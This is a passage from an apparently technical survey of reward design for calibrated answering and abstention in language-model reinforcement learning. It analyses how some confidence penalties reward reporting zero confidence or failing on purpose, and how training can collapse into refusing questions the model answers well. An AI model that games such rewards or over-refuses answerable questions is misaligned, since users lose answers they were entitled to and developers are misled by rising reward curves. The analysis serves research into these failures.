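Sahoo justifies the penalty by noting that it is smallest when confidence matches the outcome. That is true of each answer taken separately, but the model has to choose its confidence without knowing the outcome. On average the penalty costs it

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p + c(1 − 2p),

which is a straight line in c. If p is below 1/2, the line slopes upwards and the cheapest report is 0. If p is above 1/2, the cheapest report is 1. With p = 0.4, reporting 0 costs 0.40 and reporting the true 0.4 costs 0.48.

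On a hard dataset where every answer has a less than 50% chance of being correct, the best policy is to report zero confidence on every question. A question with a 45% chance would then get the same figure as one with a 5% chance. The squared penalty doesn't have this effect, because the expected penalty is lowest at c = p. The fault also shows in Theorem 1, where f′(c) is 1 and g′(c) is −1, so the ratios 1/(c − 1) and −1/c are equal only at c = 1/2.

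Unlike model C, a model that follows this incentive may still do its best on every question. It is then underconfident in the same way as model D, so ordinary measures would detect the problem. But the penalty doesn't encourage effort. When it is added at full weight to a correctness reward of 1, it cancels that reward exactly for every p below 1/2, so the model earns 0 whether it tries or not. At any greater weight, the model would earn more by failing.

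Sahoo suggested the penalty but trained no model with it. In Sahoo's experiments, confidence was the highest probability that the model gave to any of four answer options, which can't be below 0.25. A model could report zero if a developer applied the penalty to a confidence that the model writes out.

### Averaging over every threshold

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, also derived safe formulas, starting from the threshold rule, which deducts t/(1 − t) points for an error. They first put a randomly chosen t into each training prompt, but in preliminary runs its value hardly affected the model's refusals. They then had the model always answer and state a confidence c, while a fixed rule outside the model submitted the answer if c was at least t and abstained otherwise.

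A single answer with its confidence then determines what would happen at every possible threshold, so a developer can average the reward over all of them. Wu and colleagues first rescale the rule so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. This leaves the best decision at each threshold unchanged. If all thresholds between 0 and 1 count equally, a right answer earns 1 at each threshold up to c and 2t − 1 at each one above it. The average is

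c + (c − c²) = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)².

For a wrong answer, the average is

−c + (c − c²) = −c².

These are exactly the two rewards in RLCR. The derivation also shows why the reward encourages honesty. At threshold t, submitting an answer that has probability p of being correct earns 2p − 1 on average, and abstaining earns 2t − 1. If the model states a confidence c higher than p, its answer is submitted at every threshold between p and c, where abstaining would have earned 2(t − p) more on average. The loss over that range adds up to (c − p)², which is 0.09 when p = 0.6 and c = 0.9. A model that states a confidence lower than p also loses (c − p)², because it abstains at thresholds where it should have answered.

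Thresholds need not count equally. Wu and colleagues also tried a weighting that concentrates on values near 0, where guessing costs little, and near 1, where errors are very expensive. This gives a clipped logarithmic reward:

right: log(c/ε) / L, wrong: log((1 − c)/(1 − ε)) / L, with L = log((1 − ε)/ε).

Right and wrong answers both earn 0 at the floor ε, while at the ceiling a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. The logarithmic term has weight 1/L, which is about 0.19 for a floor of 1/202, nearly the same as the weight Tan and colleagues got from Theorem 1.

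Tan and colleagues explain this agreement by proving that every weakly non-hackable formula is a weighted average of the threshold rule over different thresholds, plus one constant for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong ones. The converse also holds. Choosing a safe formula therefore means deciding how much weight to give each threshold, and a developer who expects mostly high-stakes questions has reason to give more weight to high thresholds.

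The result also connects safe formulas to abstention. Stating zero confidence amounts to abstaining at every threshold, and under RLCR it earns 0 whether the answer is right or wrong. An attempt with honestly stated confidence amounts to answering only at thresholds where the expected gain is positive, so on average it can't score worse than abstaining.

### Which errors cost less

Under every non-hackable formula, the best confidence to state is the true chance of being correct, but the formulas differ in how much reward a model loses by stating another value. Tan and colleagues define the miscalibration penalty as the expected reward a model gives up by stating confidence c when the true chance is p. Under RLCR this penalty is (c − p)², so a model loses as much by overstating by 0.2 as by understating by 0.2. A formula has overconfidence bias if a model always loses less by overstating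 than by understating by the same amount, and underconfidence bias if it always loses more.

They order their formulas from overconfident to underconfident. The plain correctness reward, which doesn't penalise any confidence, comes first, followed by the Overconfidence-k family, RLCR in the middle, the Underconfidence-k family, and finally the Brier-log hybrid. In both families, a larger k moves the formula further from RLCR. Under the Brier-log hybrid, an answer given with confidence c earns c if it is right and c + log(1 − c) if it is wrong. This formula is the average of the threshold rule over all thresholds, weighted equally and without rescaling, so the very large penalties at high thresholds count in full.

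The table below gives worked examples. The middle columns are for a model that is right 70% of the time, and the last column shows the expected reward for honest effort on a question the model has a 10% chance of getting right. Tan and colleagues scaled the formulas so that a right answer at full confidence earns 1 and a wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0, which makes the figures comparable.

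| Formula | Cost of stating 0.9 | Cost of stating 0.5 | Honest effort at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Brier-1 (RLCR) | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | 0.007 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | 0.005 |

These biases would not affect a model that knew its exact chance of being right. A model that is unsure of it scores better by leaning towards the error with the smaller penalty, which under the hybrid means understating its confidence. A formula can therefore lead to low confidence even if it gives no reward for failing on purpose. Tan and colleagues suggest that a developer might use such a bias deliberately when a small model can't be both accurate and well calibrated. The models they trained mostly leaned in the predicted direction.

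The last column of the table points to a weakness in the case for fixing the formula. The theorems guarantee that failing never has a higher expected reward than trying, but the difference can be small. On a question the model has a 10% chance of answering correctly, an honest attempt has an expected reward 0.1 higher than a failure under the plain correctness reward, but only 0.01 higher under RLCR. That advantage comes entirely from the rare correct answers. An attempt with a stated confidence of 0.1 earns 0.19 if it is right and −0.01 if it is wrong, while "Unknown" with confidence 0 earns 0. If the training algorithm compares eight such attempts with one "Unknown", there is a 43% chance that all eight are wrong and "Unknown" has the highest reward in the group.

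## The view that the learning algorithm is at fault

Comparing finished policies reveals no fault in the rule that gives +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, since the best policy under that rule follows Chow's threshold. Che and colleagues argue that training under this rule can still produce a model that abstains on almost every question, because of how the algorithm changes the model from one step to the next. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *KARL* by examining the mix of outputs that the algorithm compares. If they are right, a developer can choose a sound rule and still get a model that refuses questions it could answer.

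### Two forces that fade together

Che and colleagues describe the decision to answer with a single number, v. The model answers with probability

σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)),

which is 88% at v = 2, 50% at v = 0 and about one in 3,000 at v = −8. If the model has a chance p of being right, an answer earns m = p(1 + λ) − λ on average and an abstention earns 0, so the average reward is σ(v) × m. Training moves v in proportion to the reward gradient, the rate at which the average reward changes with v:

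σ′(v) × m, where σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)).

The factor σ′(v) peaks at 0.25 when v = 0 and falls to about 0.105 at v = 2 and 0.0003 at v = −8. A model that almost never answers will still almost never answer after a small change in v, so the change hardly affects its reward.

Researchers already knew that gradients fade in this way. Che and colleagues' new observation concerns the KL anchor, the penalty that developers add to keep the model close to its starting point. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, multiplied by a strength β. If the starting model answers with probability σ(v₀), the divergence changes with v at the rate

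σ′(v) × (v − v₀).

The derivative of the divergence with respect to v is the product of two factors. The divergence changes with the answer probability at a rate equal to the difference in log-odds, v − v₀, and the answer probability changes with v at the rate σ′(v). The anchor's pull back towards the starting model therefore contains the same factor σ′(v) as the reward gradient.

Take a question with p = 0.3 and a penalty of λ = 1, so answering loses 0.4 points on average. Suppose the model starts at v₀ = 2 and the anchor has strength β = 0.01.

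| v | Answer probability | σ′(v) | Push from the reward | Pull from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | −0.042 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | −0.100 | +0.005 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.018 | −0.0071 | +0.0011 |
| −8 | 0.03% | 0.0003 | −0.00013 | +0.00003 |

The anchor pulls more weakly at v = −8 than at v = −4, unlike a spring, which pulls harder the further it stretches. The two forces would balance only at v = −38, where the model answers about three times in 10¹⁷. An entropy bonus, another common addition that rewards varied output, doesn't help because its gradient also contains σ′(v).

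The anchor's penalty for total abstention is also limited. For a model that starts by answering 88% of questions, the divergence at total abstention is log(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.02 points per question, while abstaining improves the score by 0.35 points per question if every question is like the one above. For a model fitted to public benchmark results, Che and colleagues calculate a break-even strength of 0.116 if the starting model answers 88% of questions and 0.041 if it answers 99.9%. Usual strengths are 0.001 to 0.05. For models that answer almost every question, an anchor at the top of that range would therefore make total abstention score worse than the starting policy.

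These results depend on the direction of the KL divergence, which papers name inconsistently. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) calls the usual anchor reverse KL, while Che and colleagues use "reverse" for the opposite direction. An anchor in that opposite direction would keep pulling on the model even near total abstention.

They also depend on how the training program computes the anchor. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025) shows that the loss GRPO commonly uses for it is only a first-order, biased approximation. When the model chooses between answering and abstaining, the average pull of this approximation is β(σ(v₀) − σ(v)), which does not fade as the answer rate falls. In the example, it would hold the answer rate at around 2%. But nearly all of this pull comes from sampled answers, so a model that has already dropped to one answer in 100,000 would almost never receive it. Che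 and colleagues used an unbiased version of the anchor in their full-model experiments, so those experiments don't show which effect dominates under GRPO's usual loss.

### Why questions worth answering go silent too

Fading gradients don't by themselves explain the collapse. On a question where the model does better to answer than abstain, m is positive and the reward pushes v up, even if only weakly. Che and colleagues need three conditions to explain why v falls on these questions too: answering everything must lose points on average, the model must use the same limited way of deciding when to answer across questions, and abstention must be an action the model chooses during training.

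Model B illustrates how these conditions interact. With λ = 1, answering earns 0.2 points on average on 40% of its questions and loses 0.8 on the other 60%. Suppose that a single setting controls how readily the model answers, whatever the question. The reward pushes that setting in the direction of the average,

0.4 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.40,

so the model becomes less willing to answer all its questions, including the ones on which it would gain.

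A real model can also learn to treat questions differently. Che and colleagues represent this with

v = c₀ + c₄φ,

where φ is an internal signal between 0 and 1 about the question, c₀ is the shared setting and c₄, the gain, determines how much the signal matters. They call this a shared bounded readout. Two more parameters control how φ responds to the model's internal state, so four numbers decide whether the model answers any of its questions.

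If each question had its own v instead, the collapse would not occur. Training would then settle at

v = v₀ + m/β.

With v₀ = 2 and β = 0.01, this is 22 for model B's better questions and −78 for the rest, so the model answers the first group and refuses the second, as Chow's rule prescribes. The gradient still fades on the refused questions, but this is harmless because they no longer affect the others. The anchor causes mistakes only very close to the threshold. Here the model would answer questions it should refuse when its chance of being correct is between 0.49 and 0.5.

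Che and colleagues checked the conditions in simulations with two kinds of question, which the model gets right 90% and 20% of the time. Its average chance of being right is 0.55. With λ = 4.5 the threshold is 0.82, so answering everything loses points, and the model stopped answering. With λ = 1 the threshold is 0.5, so answering everything gains points, and the same model reached the best policy. It also recovered the best policy at λ = 4.5 once they removed the limits on φ, although this took a long time. It didn't collapse when it had to answer every question and report a confidence instead of abstaining.

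A neural network falls somewhere between having a separate v for each question and having four numbers shared by all questions. It has billions of parameters, but an update that makes "I don't know" more likely on one question can easily make it more likely on others. The theory assumes that updates carry over in this way and doesn't derive it from the structure of a network.

### Rising reward, falling coverage

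During such a collapse, the average reward goes up. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that only the shared setting changes, that the anchor is too weak to matter, and that the model already answers rarely, so that σ(v) is close to e^v. If each answer loses D points on average, the average loss per question is

L = D e^v.

The reward pushes v down at the rate D e^v, which is L itself. Since L is proportional to e^v, it shrinks at the rate L × L, and the solution is

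L(t) = 1 / (t + 1/L(0)).

The average reward is −L, so it rises towards zero roughly as −1/t, where t is the number of training steps multiplied by the step size. The table starts with a model that answers 10% of questions and loses 0.4 points per answer.

| Time t | Average reward | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.040 | 10% |
| 100 | −0.008 | 2% |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 0.24% |
| 10,000 | −0.0001 | 0.02% |

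The model loses fewer points only because it answers fewer questions. A developer who watches only the reward could miss this, because the reward rises steadily and gradually levels off, as it often does in successful training.

Che and colleagues prove a more general version for their four-number readout, in which the gain and the signal change too. The loss stays below a constant divided by t and above a smaller constant divided by t log² t until shortly before the model starts to recover. The proof needs several conditions that a developer can check from training logs. One is that the anchor offsets no more than half of the reward's effect on the loss. In their main simulation, it never offset more than 0.8%, and changing the anchor's strength by a factor of 100 barely changed the curve.

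### Why recovery comes late

The collapse eventually reverses because the reward also changes the gain c₄. As the gain grows, the model's few remaining answers shift towards questions it can answer well. At λ = 1, Model B's average reward for answering would become positive once it was more than six times as likely to answer one of its better questions as one of the others, since 0.08 × 6 = 0.48. The reward would then push the shared setting up on average.

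But the gain grows only with the logarithm of time. In Che and colleagues' main simulation, the gain was about 1.8 at t = 100 and about 3.9 at t = 10,000, so it roughly doubled while t grew 100-fold. Because φ stays between 0 and 1, a gain of size M can make the odds of answering one question at most e^M times those of another. If φ had no limit, a few questions would have very strong signals, and the model could start answering those much sooner.

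In the same simulation, with λ = 4.5, the average reward became positive at about t = 11,500, when the occasional sampled answers began to gain more reward than they lost. A model that always picks its more likely option, as many deployed systems do, would have kept refusing everything until about t = 33,000. When Che and colleagues made the internal signal either weaker or stronger, such a model was still refusing everything at t = 10,000,000. They have no simple rule for the delay, and describe it as a slow phase of training that can last longer than any realistic training run.

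Gao and colleagues go further and call the collapse irreversible. This is too strong in theory, since some probability of answering always remains, but a training run that samples outputs may never draw an answer. If the model answers one time in 1,000, 99.2% of groups of eight outputs contain only abstentions. These groups provide no training signal because all their outputs earn the same reward.

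### How dividing by the group's spread erases the penalty

The argument so far applies to ordinary gradient training. GRPO adds a second problem because it divides each output's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

Consider a group with one answer and seven abstentions. If the answer earns r, the group's average is r/8. The answer therefore stands 7r/8 above the average, and the standard deviation is |r|√7/8. Dividing one by the other gives

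(7r/8) / (|r|√7/8) = +√7 if r is positive, −√7 if r is negative.

The size of r cancels, so a right answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and a wrong one about −2.65, whether the developer set the penalty at 1, 4.5 or 9. The average advantage over right and wrong answers is (2p − 1)√7, which is positive whenever p exceeds one half. A penalty of 4.5 therefore acts like a penalty of 1, and the threshold falls from 0.82 to 0.5.

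For example, on a question with p = 0.7 and a designed penalty of 4.5, each answer loses 0.65 points on average, so the model should abstain. But in groups with a single answer, the average advantage of answering is 0.4 × 2.65, or about +1.06, so training makes answers more likely. If the algorithm subtracted the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation, the average advantage would be about −0.57, and training would correctly make answers less likely.

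This happens only when answers are rare. With an answer rate of 1%, about 7.5% of groups of eight contain exactly one answer and 0.3% contain more. When groups contain several answers, the size of the penalty matters again. With λ = 4.5, three right answers and one wrong one total −1.5 points, so the group's four abstentions have a positive advantage. On questions where the model's chance of being right is between one half and Chow's threshold, training therefore lowers the answer rate when it is high and raises it when it is low. Che and colleagues calculate that the rate settles at a value proportional to 1/G, where G is the group size. How often the model answers these questions therefore depends on how many outputs the developer samples, although the penalty was supposed to determine it.

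When the chance p that an answer is correct is below one half, dividing by the standard deviation speeds up the collapse into abstention. The average loss falls like 1/t² until the answer rate reaches about 1/G, where G is the group size, and like 1/t after that. Under GRPO, a harsher penalty for wrong answers speeds up the collapse only slightly. With p = 0.3, groups of 256 and an answer rate of 5%, raising the penalty λ from 1 to 50 doubles the push towards abstention under GRPO but makes it 87 times as strong under ordinary gradient training.

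Dividing by the standard deviation can also work against total collapse. If the model answers all questions about equally rarely, training pushes it to answer even less on average only if its average chance of being correct is below one half. A model with an average chance of 0.55 and a penalty of 4.5 would tend to stop answering under ordinary gradient training, but under GRPO the push would reverse once answers became rare. The main danger for this model would be answering questions it should refuse. The division is therefore a separate fault from the collapse, which Che and colleagues observed in full language models trained without it.

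### Groups without a right answer

Gao and colleagues start with groups in which every output is either wrong or an abstention. If a group has six wrong answers and two abstentions, and λ = 1, the average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each abstention has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. A different penalty would give the same advantages. Abstentions in such a group have a positive advantage whenever they earn more than errors, however small the difference.

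The next table compares this group with others of the same size at λ = 1.

| Group of eight | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstain | – | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 abstain | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| 4 right, 2 wrong, 2 abstain | +0.90 | −1.51 | −0.30 |
| 6 right, 2 abstain | +0.58 | – | −1.73 |
| 1 wrong, 7 abstain | – | −2.65 | +0.38 |

To see which groups matter in practice, Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses per question from two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on two sets of trivia questions. They excluded groups whose outputs were all of one kind, because these have no effect, and groups without abstentions, because these don't directly affect abstention. Most of the remaining groups contained only errors and abstentions, probably because models abstain mostly on questions they don't know,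 so abstentions tend to appear alongside errors. Early in training, therefore, most of the groups that directly affect abstention increase it.

This evidence is correct but limited. In every group in the table, abstentions gain exactly when fewer than half of the attempts are right. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on another training method, derives the same fixed threshold of 0.5 for the +1, 0, −1 rule. If a model gets a question right 30% of the time, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering, so a model that learns to abstain there is optimizing the reward correctly.

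Gao and colleagues object that a model that stops trying to answer a question loses the chance to get better at it. When they trained Llama on one of the question sets with a reward for correctness alone, its accuracy rose from 38.7% to 56.3%. Under the rule with λ = 1, the best policy for the untrained model is to abstain on many questions that it could later learn to answer, because the threshold is calculated from its current chances of being right.

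Che and colleagues' analysis contains a similar effect. A model that rarely answers gets little feedback on its accuracy, so the collapse cuts off the learning that might have made answering worthwhile. In one simulation, the model's accuracy could rise high enough to make answering everything worthwhile, but it did not improve enough to escape the first of the three conditions until t = 29,000, long after the collapse.

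Gao and colleagues identify where the early push towards abstention comes from, but they don't model how it spreads to questions the model can answer. Che and colleagues model that spread with a shared readout. Neither Gao and colleagues' count of groups nor their observation that the model sometimes abstains on everything shows that the groups cause the collapse. When they compared batch sizes, accuracy dropped early at every size, but the instability was worst at the smallest, 64, where the model quickly began abstaining on everything. The mix of groups alone doesn't explain why batch size matters.

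Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, also blame the way GRPO compares outputs, but they find that it can produce either too little or too much expressed uncertainty. They give a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount in between for expressing uncertainty. When most of a group is right, uncertain outputs score below the group's average and training suppresses them. When most of the group is wrong, they score above the average and come to dominate. Zeng and colleagues call this a bias. Yet if the reward for uncertainty is 0.8, uncertain outputs have a negative advantage exactly when more than 80% of the group's attempted answers are right, which is when the model should answer under the rule. Their results support the claim that a fixed reward suits only some levels of difficulty more than the claim that GRPO misapplies the reward.

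### Proofs, simulations and trained models

The evidence for these claims varies in strength. Three of them follow from algebra and hold for any model that fits the description: the reward gradient and the anchor share a factor, total abstention has a limited KL penalty, and a single answer in a group gets an advantage of ±√7. The 1/t law is also proved, but only for smooth, continuous training of the four-number readout. It does not cover GRPO, which doesn't follow the gradient of the average reward. For GRPO, Che and colleagues calculated the average push by listing every possible group, then used it to work out the speed of collapse.

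They then trained the four-number readout on signals from a real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose other parameters stayed fixed. With division by the standard deviation, the theory predicts that the push shrinks in proportion to the answer rate raised to the power 0.5, and the measured power was 0.507. Without the division, the predicted power is 1 and the measured power was 0.951. When the group size rose from 64 to 256, the answer rate at which the penalty disappears should have fallen by a factor of about 4, and it fell by a factor of 3.79. The measurements match the theory closely, but the readout had exactly the form that the theory assumes.

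Extending the proof to models that write whole answers requires another assumption, that answers and refusals depend on separate parameters. Under that assumption, the anchor can make the collapse worse. Once training has changed the model's answers, each answer incurs a KL penalty that a refusal avoids, so the anchor pushes the model towards refusing. Ordinary language models use the same parameters for both, and Che and colleagues concede that their theorem does not cover such models.

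For full models, the evidence is therefore observational. At the end of the collapsed runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Che and colleagues measured a reward gradient of exactly zero and an anchor gradient below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which confirms that both forces had disappeared. In a comparison run that didn't collapse, the reward gradient was 108. But the experiment forced the model's first token to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the setup was very close to the theory's single v. Models that refuse in their own words remain untested, as do the clipping rule and other features of production training. All the models came from one family, and the researchers chose the training questions so that answering everything would lose points.

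The theory also has to account for successes. TruthRL, a method that trains with the +1, 0, −1 rule, and TIAR both reported fewer hallucinations without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues reply that both use λ = 1, where replacing the penalty with 1 changes nothing, and that their training questions may have been easy enough to make answering everything worthwhile. They add that a collapse into refusal would also raise the average reward. That is a fair objection to evidence from reward curves, but it doesn't explain a run whose coverage stays well above zero. TIAR also varies its abstention reward with the model's success rate, so it doesn't test a fixed rule.

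Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, found that TruthRL's coverage barely moved when they retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. This is closer to what the group calculation implies, because changing the abstention reward slightly in a group with one answer and seven abstentions would leave every advantage the same. They did not test this explanation, though, and TruthRL answered about 73% of the questions in one of their comparisons. The calculation could apply there only if the model almost never answers some questions and nearly always answers others.

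How many models meet the first condition depends on the penalty and on the training questions. In the first AA-Omniscience ranking, which uses λ = 1, nearly every model scored below zero. Che and colleagues infer that training with this rule would initially push those models towards silence, provided that each refuses whenever its confidence falls below a sharp threshold. Newer models are less likely to be pushed that way at the same penalty. Claude Fable 5.1, which has an accuracy of 68%, would gain points by answering everything. With λ = 4.5 it would lose points, because even if it correctly answered every question it now declines, its accuracy would be about 78%, below the 82% needed to break even.

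## When does rewarded abstention end in answering nothing?

Models trained with a reward for abstaining have declined between a quarter and nearly all of the questions. Whether this is a failure depends on how often the model would have answered the declined questions correctly.

### TruthRL on questions with documents

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a clear success with this rule in *TruthRL*. They trained open models with GRPO and rewards of +1, 0 and −1, which puts Chow's threshold at one half. The training questions came from CRAG, a factual question-answering dataset, and the models could consult retrieved documents in the main experiments. A language model graded the answers. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

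| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Reward for correctness alone | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| +1, 0, −1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

The TruthRL model gave 3.7 fewer right answers and 20.1 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the model trained on correctness alone. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time.

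Wei and colleagues also found that, during training, abstention rose in groups of outputs that contained only errors and abstentions, and fell in groups that contained abstentions and at least one right answer. A model learning to abstain on every question would have abstained more in both. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the sampled outputs determine a group's category, so a question can change category as the model changes.

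The abstention rate also rose with the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns a points and an answer has probability p of being correct, answering has the higher expected score only when 2p − 1 exceeds a, so the threshold for p is (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried a = −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which give thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the model abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions. The abstention rate changed far less in the version that Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained, so the effect seems to depend on the setup.

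### The same reward on NaturalQuestions

Gao and colleagues used the same reward on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions people had typed into a search engine. Their models had no documents to consult and answered without reasoning first.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 41% |
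| Llama 3.1 8B | Correctness alone | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correctness alone | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1, 0, −1 | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 70% |

Both models abstained far more after training with this reward, disproportionately on questions they would have got wrong. The accuracy of the remaining answers rose to 75% for Llama and 70% for Qwen, while random abstention would have left it at 41% and 34%. Per 100 questions, Llama lost 3.8 right answers and avoided 43.8 wrong ones. Qwen lost 11.1 right answers, almost half of those it had, and avoided 39.4 wrong ones.

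Whether Qwen's result counts as a failure depends on the measure. Its average training reward rises from −0.215 to +0.068 per question, while the version trained on correctness alone would score −0.26. Gao and colleagues instead use a reliability score,

(1 − U)(1 − F) + U × T,

where T, U and F are the shares of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers. When U is high, this score depends mostly on the number of right answers. It falls from 44.9 to 26.0 for Qwen, although it rises from 44.3 to 59.8 for Llama.

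A better argument for calling these models too cautious is that they could have learned to answer more questions. Llama's accuracy was 21.4 points higher after training on correctness alone, but it also gave 32.2 more wrong answers per 100 questions. The abstaining model therefore scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.66 times the credit for a correct one.

Results on other kinds of question are also evidence against a general loss of willingness to answer. The Qwen model that declined 83.0% of NaturalQuestions declined only 8.2% of the multiple-choice science questions in ARC-Challenge and 3.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The untrained model answers almost nine in ten questions correctly on both sets.

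The results are less favourable on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Training raised Llama's abstention rate from 2.1% to 28.1%, while right answers fell from 64.3% to 53.4% and wrong ones from 33.6% to 18.5%. About 42% of the additional abstentions thus replaced right answers. Because this average is close to the 50% at which abstaining stops being worthwhile, the model probably abstained on some questions it should have answered.

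### Total collapse early in training

These final rates are different from the total abstention that Gao and colleagues saw early in training with batches of 64 questions. If total abstention is irreversible, as they believe, the run that ended with 53.6% abstention never reached 100%. For their main comparison, they searched over batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256, and a search for the best batch size tends to discard failed runs. The final rates may therefore understate how often this reward leads to total abstention.

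The reward and the questions were the same at every batch size, so the reward formula alone doesn't determine whether the model collapses. Smaller batches make each update noisier. They also mean more updates for the same data, since one pass through the 19,200 training questions takes 300 batches of 64 but only 75 of 256. Either difference could help push a model to the point where it no longer samples answers, but Gao and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate them.

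### Silence on questions the model can answer

We can show that a model abstains too much only if we know whether it could have answered the questions it declined. Che and colleagues measured this directly. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions with a penalty of λ = 4.5, so the model should answer only when it has at least an 82% chance of being right. Of the training questions, 80% were hard (the model got them right 15% to 35% of the time) and 20% were easy (it got them right at least 90% of the time).

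Under this rule the model should answer the easy fifth of the questions and decline the rest. An answer with a 95% chance of being right gains about 0.7 points on average. Answering everything would lose about 2.4 points per question, given the 23% accuracy the grading program measured on the hard questions.

At several points during training, Che and colleagues made the model answer 500 held-out easy questions, 256 times each. It was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout. But when it could refuse, its median probability of answering fell in all three runs, from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000.

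Each run had a matching run in which the hard questions contributed no reward signal and everything else stayed the same, including the KL anchor and the random numbers used for sampling. In the matching runs, the median on the easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every measurement. The reward signal from the hard questions therefore caused the model to refuse the easy ones. This is much stronger evidence that abstention spread harmfully than a high final abstention rate alone.

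The comparison doesn't prove that the spread works as the theory says. Every response had to begin with a symbol for answering or refusing, so a general preference for the refusal symbol would make the model refuse every question. The model might learn this preference before it learns to tell hard questions from easy ones. This is compatible with the theory's shared readout, but the required symbol could also make collapse faster than in a model that refuses in its own words.

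Training a model to refuse some questions can also make it refuse others it answers well, even when fading reward gradients play no part. R-Tuning uses supervised fine-tuning, with no reward, to teach a model to write "I don't know" for training questions it repeatedly fails. Gao and colleagues found that after R-Tuning, Llama declined 87.8% of ARC-Challenge questions, and its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 10.3%. When Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning on GSM8K, the model declined 91.3% of the problems, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. Neither set resembles the factual questions used for training.

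### A collapse that reversed

Che and colleagues repeated the experiment once with a 7-billion-parameter model, which was more cautious from the start. When allowed to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer, compared with 91% without that option. It still collapsed within ten steps. In the matching run without a reward signal from the hard questions, the median probability of answering rose from 0.555 to 0.930 over the same ten steps.

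The median in the collapsed run stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps, recovered somewhere between steps 6,310 and 7,943, and ended at 1.0. The mean ended at only 0.65, so the model answered most of the easy questions almost every time but still often refused a substantial minority.

This recovery shows that a collapse isn't always permanent, but few developers could rely on it. At a batch size of 128, Gao and colleagues' whole training set is 150 batches, so their training would have ended long before step 6,000. The smaller model hadn't recovered by step 8,000 in any of its three runs. The larger model had only one run, which isn't enough to tell whether size made the difference.

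### Do easier questions explain TruthRL's success?

Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because answering everything would not have lost points on its training questions. The published scores allow a rough test of this explanation.

At λ = 1, a model that answers every question must be right half the time to break even. An untrained model already abstains on some questions, so its accuracy when answering everything isn't known exactly, but we can calculate what share of those abstentions would have to become right answers for it to reach 50%. Llama with documents, for example, is right on 48.8% of the questions and abstains on 7.7%, so it would need right answers on another 1.2% of the questions, or 16% of its abstentions.

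| Run | Right before training | Abstained before training | Share of abstentions needed to break even | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Llama 70B, documents | 58.5% | 15.1% | None | 24.8% |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama 8B, documents | 48.8% | 7.7% | 16% | 24.0% |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama 8B, no documents | 40.1% | 15.4% | 64% | 45.0% |
| Wei and colleagues, Qwen 7B, no documents | 30.6% | 21.3% | 91% | 66.4% |
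| Gao and colleagues, Qwen 7B | 23.0% | 32.5% | 83% | 83.0% |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama 8B | 38.7% | 6.0% | Impossible | 53.6% |

The explanation fits TruthRL's results with documents, where Llama 70B would gain points by answering everything and Llama 8B would probably at least break even. It fits less well without documents, because for the same to hold, the models would have to be right on most of the questions they had declined. This counts against the explanation only if those models were also trained without documents, since the explanation depends on their accuracy on the training questions.

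Gao and colleagues' Llama run is a clearer test because its training and test questions come from the same set. Even if the untrained model had been right on every question it declined, its accuracy would have been only 44.7%. Answering everything would therefore have lost points, yet the trained model still answered 46.4% of the questions, with much higher accuracy than before.

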